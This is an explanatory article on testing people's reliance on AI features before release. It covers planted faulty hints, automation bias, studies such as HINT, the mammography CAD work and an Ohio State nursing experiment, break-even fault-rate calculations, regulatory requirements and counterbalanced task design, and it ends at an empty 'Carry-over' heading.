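# Testing how people work with an AI feature before release: matched tasks, deliberately faulty hints and measures of behaviour

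## What a faulty-hint test is and why it is done

A faulty-hint test is an experiment on people who work with an AI feature. Testers give participants a series of tasks, let the AI help, and deliberately make some of that help wrong. Because the testers know the right answers, they can tell whether a participant followed or caught each mistake. They run the test before release, while the makers can still change the feature and its errors can't yet affect customers.

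Suppose an email program has a feature that marks messages containing an appointment. A participant gets an inbox of 40 messages, ten of which contain an appointment, and has to enter every appointment in a calendar. The testers have set the feature to mark only eight of those ten messages, and to mark two others that contain no appointment. Each mark is a hint, which in this field can be any AI output that a person may use in a task, such as a label, a recommendation, a draft or a piece of code.

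One of the two wrong marks is on a message about last week's meeting, next to a button for adding the event. This is a silent fault, because nothing on the screen signals the mistake and participants can find it only by reading the message. A participant who presses the button after two seconds, without opening the message, has accepted the faulty hint. Another who opens the message, reads for fifteen seconds and moves on has questioned the hint and rejected it. A third who presses the button, but later comes across the message again and deletes the entry, has corrected the mistake. The program logs every click with its time, so the testers learn what each person did and how long it took without having to ask.

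Afterwards they compare the calendar with the answer key, and with the same person's work on a similar inbox with the feature switched off. Without this unaided baseline, they could not tell whether a participant overlooked an appointment because the feature had failed to mark it or because the message was easy to overlook anyway. The example simplifies a set-up from *HINT* (Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft Research proposal for testing AI features together with their users.

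### Why separate scores are not enough

Before releasing a feature, a team normally knows how often the AI is right on a set of test questions, and it may know how well people do without the AI. These two figures do not show how accurate people will be when they use the feature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

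What the separate scores leave out is how people treat right hints and wrong ones. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of right hints after which the person gives the right answer, and *w* the share of wrong hints after which the person gives the right answer all the same. Then:

joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Testing the AI alone measures *a* but not *r* or *w*. In the bird task, even if people always answered correctly when the hint was right (*r* = 1), they must have corrected at least 63% of the wrong hints, since (0.90 − 0.73) / 0.27 is about 0.63. In the review task, they must have answered wrongly on at least 5% of the cases where the hint was right. If they handled wrong hints as well as they handled reviews unaided (*w* = 0.55), that figure rises to about a quarter. The overall accuracy is consistent with either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible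 hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can lead to a considerably different conclusion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports such a split for 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy well above their baseline on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but brought no meaningful gain on the others, where people needed help most.

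### Why testers plant the faults

A good feature makes few mistakes, so a team that relies on those alone will have few to study. If 2% of hints are wrong and the errors occur at random, a participant who works through 50 hints sees one faulty hint on average, and more than a third of participants see none.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what film readers do when computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, misses a cancer. An earlier clinical trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found no significant effect of the software on the readers' average performance, but it included only about 16 cases in which the software missed a cancer. The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. These misses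 were real errors chosen from the manufacturer's files. The researchers kept the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial, so that readers would not notice how much worse the software performed on these cases.

In daily use, often nobody knows that a hint was wrong. The mammography team could rely on biopsies and later screening rounds, but few office tasks have a comparable check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that text from a language model may be partly right, and that some tasks have no agreed right answer. They propose controlled studies with planted errors as one source of data. A tester who changes one figure in an otherwise sound summary knows where the fault is and what the figure should be, but still has to check the rest of the summary for the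 AI's own errors.

Planting has a price, because people adjust to the errors they meet. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge saw the difficulty early. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered the idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, and rejected it on the ground that they would stop trusting the system. A test with too many faults runs the same risk: it may measure how people treat a bad product when the team is about to ship a fairly good one. (Experimenters in the 1990s varied an aid's past reliability to see how closely people then watched it.)

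### Reliance, automation bias and awareness

Reliance means acting on a hint. It is a matter of behaviour, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone may distrust an AI and follow it to save time. Over-reliance is accepting a hint that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting right hints and rejecting wrong ones, so every encounter with a hint falls into one of four cells:

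| | Person accepts the hint | Person rejects the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Hint is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A single accuracy score can hide how people respond to right and wrong hints. Take 100 yes-or-no questions on which 80 hints are right and 20 wrong. One participant accepts every hint and scores 80. Another rejects 12 of the right hints and 12 of the wrong ones, and also scores 80 (68 + 12). The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong hints accepted, is 100% for the first participant and 40% for the second, and their scores would diverge quickly if the AI got worse after release. For much the same reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer.

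Discounting correct advice (the top right cell) deserves as much attention as following incorrect advice (the bottom left). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A test with only faulty hints would have missed this, and a participant who ignored the AI would have scored best on it.

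Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without seeking or weighing other evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a cockpit study from the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it, as when a participant in the email example enters last week's meeting in the calendar. A person makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when the participant passes over an appointment that has no mark.

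*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of such experiments, shows both errors and how much reliance can differ from trust. In one experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six of the events, and it recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

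- Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average; students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.
- Students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

When asked afterwards, the students with the aid estimated its reliability at about 82%, though it was 94%. They followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its reliability, so a questionnaire on trust would have given little warning of the problem. Over all 100 events, they still gave more correct responses than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), so judging the aid only by the total would have led to recommending it.

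Awareness is knowing what the AI has done, what state the task is in and whether something is wrong. It differs from reliance because a person can reject a faulty hint by luck, or accept a correct one without knowing what it changed. Bainbridge described how industrial plant operators who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and decides with minimal information.

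### From control rooms to software testing

The worry behind these tests is older than AI features. Bainbridge's central irony is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". She noted that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and that the old remedy of making operators keep a log fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her argument draws on earlier research and industrial practice. The paper contains no test with planted faults, but it explains why one might be needed.

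The experimental design comes from flight simulator studies in the 1990s, in which researchers scripted an automation failure at a chosen moment and checked whether anyone noticed. Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots this way, which matters because the 80 people in Skitka's experiment were undergraduates who took part for course credit.

The mammography study then applied the idea to medicine. Twenty readers saw the new set of cases with the software's marks, and did so unexpectedly badly that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software. For cancers the software had not marked at all, readers made the correct decision 21% of the time with the software and 46% without it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers had come to treat the absence of a mark as a sign that a case was normal. Four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire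 had not noticed the change in the software and thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

The researchers acknowledge that they added the second group only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random, and part of the gap may come from differences between the readers. Six of the cancers were also probably invisible on film, but the gap on unmarked cancers remained without them, at 33% against 54%. The difference is still striking because the software had appeared harmless, on average, in a trial with more readers and three times as many cases.

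*HINT* brought the approach into ordinary software development. Chen and colleagues saw shortcomings in the usual methods. Offline tests score the AI on stored examples without involving users, so they cannot show how users adapt. A/B tests, which give different versions of a working product to different groups of customers, show behaviour on a large scale, but only after the errors have reached customers. *HINT* instead has crowd workers (people who do small paid jobs online) use a prototype over several sessions. In the published trials, each person did two sessions with the AI off and then four with it on. The testers set the accuracy of the appointment-marking feature at either 50% or 80%, meaning that it marked that share of the appointments and that share of its marks were right. A log recorded working time, messages opened, corrections and uptake of the AI's suggestions.

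The researchers ran eight tests on two email features and analysed data from 313 participants. People with the better version of the marking feature took up more of its suggestions and opened fewer messages, but were about as accurate as people with the worse version. Sessions without AI showed that this was because the group with the better version happened to be weaker at the task from the start, and had gained more. In other tests, the feature changed halfway through. People used it less when it got worse, but their use did not rise to match when it improved. One participant wrote that they ignored the feature because it was wrong so often.

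Nine of 13 practitioners who looked at the resulting reports said they would use the method for their own features. The others doubted that it would fit their way of working, or that a stranger could judge a feature that depends on a user's personal context. The method's measure of uptake counts every accepted suggestion, right or wrong, so it does not distinguish the four cells above. Later work has focused on separating reliance on right suggestions from reliance on wrong ones. In an Ohio State University study, for example, nurses judged patients with the help of AI predictions, some right and some misleading.

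The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found little research or guidance on evaluating people and AI together at the limits of what the AI can do. It cited a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand.

### What pooled experiments have found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed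 the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most faulty-hint tests.

Most of that AI was not generative, but the result has so far been the same with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI only, and had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure is based on the 171 effect sizes for which the experimenters had also measured the AI by itself. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains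 over people alone, so 0.53 may be too high.

These averages are more useful to a team as a warning than as a forecast for its own feature, because in both analyses more than 92% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments, not chance in sampling. When people using the AI do worse than the AI alone, they may have accepted its wrong hints or replaced its right ones with something worse. A team cannot tell from an overall performance score which of these problems to fix.

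## Deciding what the test must settle

People often propose human oversight as a safeguard against an AI's mistakes, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that they typically don't say what it should consist of. A team cannot test whether oversight works until it has decided who the overseers are, what work they do, which faults they should catch and how many they may miss.

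In an invented example, an insurer has built a feature that tells claims handlers whether a claim meets the rules of the policy. The handler sees this hint, can open the claim and the policy, and then approves or refuses the claim. The insurer decides 10,000 claims a month. In tests of the AI by itself, 10% of its hints were wrong. The managers have told the board that handlers will catch the mistakes.

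### From a promise to a claim

The managers first have to say which people they mean. Gaube and colleagues separate those who do a task with an AI, such as a radiologist reading scans, from those who oversee the work, such as a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. At this insurer nobody reviews a claim after the handler, so the promise depends on handlers alone. If team leaders reviewed every refusal, the test would have to include them too, with only as much time and authority as they have at work. New recruits may also behave differently from people with ten years' experience, in which case the team needs separate results for each group.

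The choice of faults matters just as much. A hint can wrongly support a claim, which costs the insurer money, or wrongly oppose one, which leaves a customer without a payment they were owed. If the AI misreads a date or applies last year's policy, the fault is silent because nothing on the screen reveals it. If the feature fails to load the policy and displays an error message, the fault is visible. Handlers who respond correctly to the error message might still miss the wrong date.

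The team can set a tolerable miss rate by working back from the number of wrong decisions it is willing to accept. Out of 10,000 claims a month, 1,000 come with a faulty hint. Suppose the managers can accept 350 wrong decisions on those claims, which is a miss rate of 35%. Handlers working without the AI get 30% of claims wrong, so they would make about 300 mistakes on those claims anyway. Promising a miss rate of 10% would mean claiming that people do much better with a misleading hint than with none.

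The promise has now become something that a test can refute:

> Handlers with at least six months' experience, deciding motor claims at their usual pace, will make the wrong decision on no more than 35% of the claims where the feature has silently misapplied a rule.

This is a claim about error detection, one of three ways in which Gaube and colleagues think oversight can reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The most demanding is synergy, where people accept sound outputs and correct faulty ones so well that the combination outperforms either alone. A company that has tested only handover has no evidence for the other two. If the insurer's managers mean to claim synergy, their test needs more conditions than a test of error detection.

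### The conditions to compare

Five conditions give a full picture. The accuracy figures for the invented feature are:

| Condition | Correct decisions | What the team cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers unaided | 70% | Whether the hints changed anything |
| Handlers with right hints | 90% | How much good the feature does, and how often handlers overrule it when it is right |
| Handlers with faulty hints | 45% | How many of the AI's mistakes get through |
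| Handlers with hints at the natural fault rate | 85.5%, if they behave as in the two rows above | Whether handlers are as careful when faults are rare |
| AI alone | 90% | Whether the handlers improve on the AI |

Participants usually meet right and faulty hints in the same session, and the testers separate the two afterwards.

The fourth condition is worth running even though faulty hints are rare in it, because the figure of 85.5% is only a prediction, from 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 45%. Suppose the team ran it and measured 83%. That is just 2.5 percentage points lower, but if handlers still got 90% right when the hint was right, they must have corrected only 20% of the faulty hints, less than half the share they corrected when faults were common.

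The AI-alone condition takes almost no extra work, since the team already has the hints and the right answers. Of the 1,000 faulty hints a month, handlers correct 450. Of the 9,000 right hints, they overrule 900. The AI alone would make 1,000 wrong decisions, while handlers using it make 1,450 and would make 3,000 unaided. The feature therefore more than halves the handlers' errors, but their involvement adds 450 errors to what the AI would make alone. At these rates of correction and overruling, the combination beats both the AI alone and unaided handlers only if the fault rate is between about 18% and 44%. Below 18%, handlers introduce more errors than they correct, and above 44% they would do better without the feature.

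The team may still have good reasons to keep handlers in charge, such as a customer's right to have a person decide. If so, it should give those reasons without promising greater accuracy.

### The nursing study

The figures for the claims feature are invented, but an experiment with nurses found the same pattern of gain and loss. Morey, Rayo and Woods, three engineers at Ohio State University, describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to play the part of someone monitoring patients from a distance. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates, and every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory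 results. The researchers varied what the AI added to this display:

- nothing
- a percentage, predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's record
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. The researchers then split the results by how correct or misleading the AI's prediction was for each patient.

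With the most correct predictions, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. With the most misleading ones, they performed 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to performance without AI, not percentage points of accuracy. Morey and colleagues do not give the formula, but the measure cannot be the share of correct answers, because that could never fall by more than 100%. A score based on concern ratings could fall further if participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. The article reports that, when predictions were misleading, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

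An average could have hidden this. Suppose the predictions had been most correct for eight patients out of ten and most misleading for the other two. If we take the middle of each range and treat both as percentages of the same baseline, the average improvement is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 108, or about 26%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool.

Separate tests of nurses and AI would have been misleading in a different way. When the algorithm's prediction was misleading, nurses failed on cases they could have handled alone. Tested separately, each would have seemed able to cover the other's weaknesses, because some of the cases the algorithm struggled with were easy for nurses working without it. This result fits poorly with Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis that skill at a task helps people judge when to overrule the AI. The hypothesis may hold on average across tasks,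 but a team cannot assume that people will catch a fault just because they would have got the case right by themselves.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though the highlighted data could have shown participants that the prediction was wrong. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo told the university's news service that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that the participants had neither slacked nor knowingly handed the decision to the AI. If so, telling people to stay alert would probably not help much.

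The study had 462 participants but only ten cases, so the most misleading predictions must come from a few patients, whose peculiarities may explain some of the drop. Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show how experienced staff would do. I therefore expect the direction of the result to carry over to other tools more readily than its size.

### Testing across a range of difficulty

The study is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method the same group has developed since 2020. The tester measures people and AI together while making the situation steadily harder, then examines how performance changes. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo explain that the aim is to anticipate how people and AI will cope together in untested situations. If performance declines gradually as hints get worse, a hint slightly worse than any in the test will probably do moderate damage.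 If performance suddenly collapses at some point, the system is brittle, and the team should not trust it near that point.

For the claims feature, the team could grade hints by how misleading they are. A mild fault would be citing the wrong clause for the right verdict. A more serious fault would be giving the wrong verdict on a borderline claim, and an even more serious one would be confidently approving a claim the policy plainly excludes. The team would compare handlers' decisions at each grade with unaided decisions on similar claims.

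This kind of extrapolation works only for the type of difficulty the tester varied. A test that varies how wrong the feature's verdicts are gives little idea of what happens when the feature mixes up two customers. Morey and colleagues concede that testing before release cannot cover everything that will happen in use. They also warn against simply patching each failure a test uncovers, because patches can introduce new weaknesses. They recommend working on people's ability to recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

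### The break-even fault rate

Once the team knows the gain from right hints and the loss from faulty ones, it can calculate how many faults the feature can have before it does more harm than good. Let:

- *b* be the gain in accuracy when the hint is right: 90% − 70% = 20 points, or 0.20
- *h* be the loss in accuracy when the hint is faulty: 70% − 45% = 25 points, or 0.25
- *e* be the fault rate
- *k* be the cost of an error that the AI causes, relative to the cost of an error that it prevents

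A share 1 − *e* of the claims come with a right hint and bring the gain *b*. The remaining share *e* bring the loss *h*, which counts *k* times. The net benefit per claim is therefore:

(1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *k* × *h*

Setting this to zero and solving for *e* gives the break-even fault rate:

*e\** = *b* / (*b* + *k* × *h*)

If all errors count equally (*k* = 1), *e\** is 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%. If an error caused by the AI counts five times as much (*k* = 5), *e\** is 0.20 / 1.45, or 14%.

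The insurer might choose a *k* above 1 because a handler's own mistakes are scattered, while the AI may make the same mistake on every claim of a certain kind and refuse a whole group of customers before anyone notices. Choosing *k* requires a judgement about harm that a test cannot supply. But the team can calculate how large *k* would have to be before the feature stopped being worthwhile, which is 7.2 at the actual fault rate of 10%. People who put *k* at 2 or 5 can then agree to go ahead, while someone who puts it at 10 has a reason to object.

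The formula assumes that *b* and *h* stay the same whether one hint in two is wrong or one in fifty. If handlers check less when faults are rare, *h* will be larger in daily use than in the test, and the true break-even rate will be lower.

It also assumes that claims with faulty hints are as hard for unaided handlers as the others. The tester can arrange this by planting faults in matched claims, but an AI's natural mistakes may fall elsewhere. In the nursing study, some of the AI's mistakes fell on cases that people found easy. If unaided handlers would get 85% of the claims with faulty hints right, and still 70% of the rest, the loss rises from 25 points to 40. The break-even rate then drops to 33% for *k* = 1 and to 9% for *k* = 5, and the 9% is below the feature's actual fault rate.

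### When a test with people is worth its cost

Tests with people are slow. The team has to recruit participants, obtain ethical approval where that applies, and pay for hours of work each time the feature changes. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should evaluate people and AI together much more often, but they don't want to do it for every version of a model. They propose three tiers:

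1. Tests of the AI alone, which are fast and cheap, to screen for basic capability.
2. Substitutes for tests with people, at moderate cost, to try out designs quickly. One possibility is an AI model that simulates a user.
3. Tests with real participants, for systems close to release or for establishing how well people and AI do in a new field.

The insurer would use the first tier to find the fault rate of 10%. In the second, it could have a language model play the handler, which might reveal that a hint is ambiguously worded. But this would not show how many faulty hints a real handler would accept when tired. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users built on language models probably under-represent cognitive biases, fatigue and the diversity of real users. Automation bias is one such bias, and a faulty-hint test is meant to measure it.

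A test in the third tier is worth running if its result could change a decision. Suppose the insurer is already fairly sure that right hints raise accuracy by 20 points. With a fault rate of 10% and *k* = 1, faulty hints would have to lower accuracy by 180 points to cancel that gain, but they cannot lower it by more than 70, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. The feature would therefore reduce errors even if handlers followed every faulty hint, and the insurer does not need a large test to establish this. With *k* = 5, a loss of 36 points is enough to cancel the gain. Handlers might well lose that much, so the team has to measure the loss. Whatever the value of *k*, the team also has to run the test if it wants to claim that handlers catch the AI's mistakes.

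When to test is harder to decide. Kulveit and colleagues reserve real participants mainly for systems approaching release, while Morey and colleagues want to test earlier, before changes to the AI become too expensive. A team can do both if the early test is small. Testing a rough prototype with a dozen handlers can show that almost nobody opens the policy once a hint is on the screen, and the team can save the full test for the version it intends to release.

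### What regulators ask

For some systems, the law also affects this decision. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

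The article doesn't set a miss rate or prescribe an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which a company might try to do with a training slide. But awareness of the bias is weak protection against it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong but still followed most of its wrong recommendations. A faulty-hint test would give much better evidence that people can oversee the system effectively, which is the article's first requirement.

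Providers now have more time to produce such evidence. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to technical standards and official guidelines that are still unfinished.

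The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much more specific about how to test medical devices with users. It reissued its main guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026, and the firm Research Collective judges that the process has stayed largely the same since 2016. In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The test should cover every critical task, including rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and the manufacturer should define success for each task beforehand. Participants should get the same training as real users, followed by a break so that they have time to forget some of it. They should not think aloud during the test, because people who do so behave differently than they would in actual use. The manufacturer's employees should take part only in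 rare cases.

Fifteen people can reveal a common problem but cannot establish a miss rate. If a device leads one user in ten to make a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. If none of them does, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. According to National Academies slides on the reasoning behind the figure of 15, a study with full statistical power would need hundreds or thousands of participants. The FDA instead wants manufacturers to investigate the cause of each error they observe and interview the participant about it.

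For AI, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which Henry and Forton (2026) still described as a draft in February 2026, comes closer to comparing conditions. It distinguishes standalone tests of a model from reader studies, in which the intended users do the task both with and without the device. Reader studies are typically the main evidence for AI that helps doctors interpret medical images. They give an unaided baseline and an overall result with AI, but a manufacturer can report both without separating results for correct hints from results for faulty ones.

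There is another gap when the AI changes but the interface does not. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, includes the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. A manufacturer that improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface need only submit a conclusion and a short summary on human factors. FDA staff stressed that this rule applies to the paperwork, and that manufacturers must still decide for themselves when to test with users. They have reason to test, since a better algorithm may make different mistakes and people may check its output less.

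### Setting the pass mark in advance

A team that has spent a year on a feature will be tempted to find almost any result good enough. Writing down the thresholds before the first participant starts protects against this. In its draft, the FDA asks for success and failure criteria set in advance and a comparison that accounts for chance. The manufacturer generally has to compare the goal with the limit of the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data), not just with the single best estimate.

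The insurer needs two thresholds because it has two questions. The first is whether the feature does more good than harm. With a fault rate of 10% and *k* = 5, handlers must get at least 34% of the claims with faulty hints right, provided the gain on the other claims stays at 20 points. The second is whether handlers catch the AI's mistakes as promised. For that, they must get at least 65% of the claims with faulty hints right, which means a miss rate of no more than 35%.

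Suppose handlers get 45% right, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 51%. The whole interval is above 34% and below 65%, so the feature passes on the first question and fails on the second. The insurer can release it as a tool that reduces errors, but it cannot rely on handlers to catch the AI's mistakes. If the team had not set both thresholds before the test, it could have chosen the more favourable one after seeing the results.

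A result is inconclusive if its interval includes the threshold. If handlers had got 67% right, with an interval from 61% to 73%, the result would be compatible with both a pass and a fail on the second question. The team should decide beforehand what to do in that case, such as recruiting a fixed number of additional handlers or treating the result as a fail. It must not keep adding participants until the result is favourable.

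Some errors are too serious for the team to set an acceptable rate. If the feature could lead a handler to refuse cover for urgent surgery, the team may decide that even one such error will stop the release until they find the cause. Similarly, when serious errors persist in a device's final test, the FDA lets the manufacturer go ahead only if the manufacturer can show that it cannot practically reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

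The team should also write down in the plan which version of the AI it is testing and what counts as a miss. A handler who approves a bad claim and reverses the decision ten minutes later has caught the fault if payments go out overnight, but not if they go out immediately.

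## Matching the tasks and assigning them to people

The insurer's pass marks are percentages of claims decided correctly, and a team could reach almost any percentage by choosing easier or harder claims. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people checking an AI agent's code fixed the silent fault 8% of the time in one task and 75% in another. If a team gave the harder task only to people with the old version of a feature and the easier one only to people with the new version, it would mistake the difference between the tasks for an improvement. The team therefore needs sets of tasks that are about equally hard, and a way of assigning them that cancels any remaining differences.

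### Building the sets

The insurer can start with a random sample of 60 motor claims from last year's files. It should remove the names but keep the badly scanned letters and irrelevant attachments. A claim invented for the test would probably contain little except the facts that matter, so a wrong date would stand out more than it does in a real one.

Next, the team has to settle the right answers without using the AI. Two senior handlers who have not seen the hints decide each claim separately, with as much time as they want, and a third resolves disagreements. The team can't rely on the decisions already in the files, because handlers working alone get 30% of claims wrong. Medical studies sometimes have a more reliable source of right answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested pathologists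 with PulmoFoundation, an AI model that classifies images of lung tissue. Some cases were samples frozen and examined during an operation. For these, the researchers took the right answer from the final diagnosis, which pathologists make later on better-preserved tissue.

Guo and colleagues left out cases for which nobody could establish a definite diagnosis. The insurer will have to do the same with claims on which its senior handlers cannot agree, but it should report how many it dropped. Because those claims also come up in daily work, accuracy there will probably be lower than in the test.

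The team then runs a pilot without AI. If 30 handlers each decide 40 of the 60 claims, the team gets 20 decisions per claim and can see how many were right and how long they took. It can pair a claim that 14 handlers got right in about five minutes with one that 13 got right in six. It should not pair either with a claim that took eleven minutes, since people may be more tempted to accept a hint when checking takes long. For each pair, the team tosses a coin to put one claim in set A and the other in set B. The pilot handlers now know the claims, so they cannot take part in the main test.

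Claims that everyone or no one gets right without a hint are usually of little use. If all 20 handlers decide a claim correctly by themselves, a right hint cannot improve their decisions. If none of them does, the team cannot tell whether a faulty hint caused a wrong decision. But easy claims can still show whether faulty hints do harm. In the nursing study, misleading predictions made nurses fail on cases they could have handled alone. The team could therefore keep a few easy claims for faulty hints and report them separately.

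Suppose 40 claims remain, enough for two sets of 20. The matching is still rough, because a claim that 14 of 20 handlers got right could have a true success rate from 46% to 88% (the 95% confidence interval). Across the 20 pairs, many of these errors cancel out.

Measuring difficulty in a pilot with different people avoids a bias that comes from using the main test to measure it. Guo and colleagues had no independent ratings of difficulty, so they ranked cases by how many of their eight pathologists had got them wrong without AI. They then found that AI helped most on the hardest cases. Some of that gain would have appeared even if the AI had been useless. If every pathologist has an 80% chance of being right on each of a set of cases, five or fewer of the eight will be right on about one case in five by chance alone, and those cases will look hard. When the same pathologists read those cases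 again, their average will return to 80% without any help.

### One condition each, or all of them

In a between-participants design, each handler works in only one condition. The team randomly assigns handlers to work with or without the AI. Both groups can decide the same claims, so the team doesn't need matched sets. But handlers differ in skill, and if the groups are small, one may end up with more of the better handlers.

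In a crossover, every handler works in every condition, on different claims, and the team compares each person with themselves. If *ρ* is the correlation between a person's scores in two conditions, a crossover needs (1 − *ρ*) / 2 times as many participants as a design that assigns each person to one condition, for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5 that is a quarter as many, although each person does two sessions.

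People change between sessions as they get used to the form or get tired. If everyone worked unaided first, any improvement from practice would be attributed to the AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a study with this weakness. Its 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases without a language model and then the same 40 with one, all on the same day, so some of any improvement could have come from seeing the cases a second time.

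Experimenters deal with this by counterbalancing, which means varying the order and the task sets so that each condition gets every combination equally often. Two conditions and two sets require four groups of equal size. In the table below, unaided handlers get 70% of set A right in their first session. Despite the matching, set B is 6 points easier. Practice adds 4 points in the second session, and the AI adds 10.

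| Group | First session | Second session | AI minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, unaided: 70% | Set B, with AI: 90% | 20 |
| 2 | Set B, unaided: 76% | Set A, with AI: 84% | 8 |
| 3 | Set A, with AI: 80% | Set B, unaided: 80% | 0 |
| 4 | Set B, with AI: 86% | Set A, unaided: 74% | 12 |

The average of the four differences is 10 points, which is the true effect. No single group gives that result, and someone who saw only group 3 might conclude that the AI is useless.

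The faulty hints should also rotate among the claims. If the same four claims always had faulty hints, a low score on them might only mean that those claims were harder. The team can divide each set of 20 claims into five lots of four and prepare five versions of the set, each with the faulty hints in a different lot. A fifth of the handlers who see a given claim with AI then get a faulty hint for it, and the rest get a correct one. Four groups and five versions make 20 combinations, so the team should recruit handlers in multiples of 20. It should also shuffle the claims so that faulty hints don't always come at the same point in the session.

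### Carry-over

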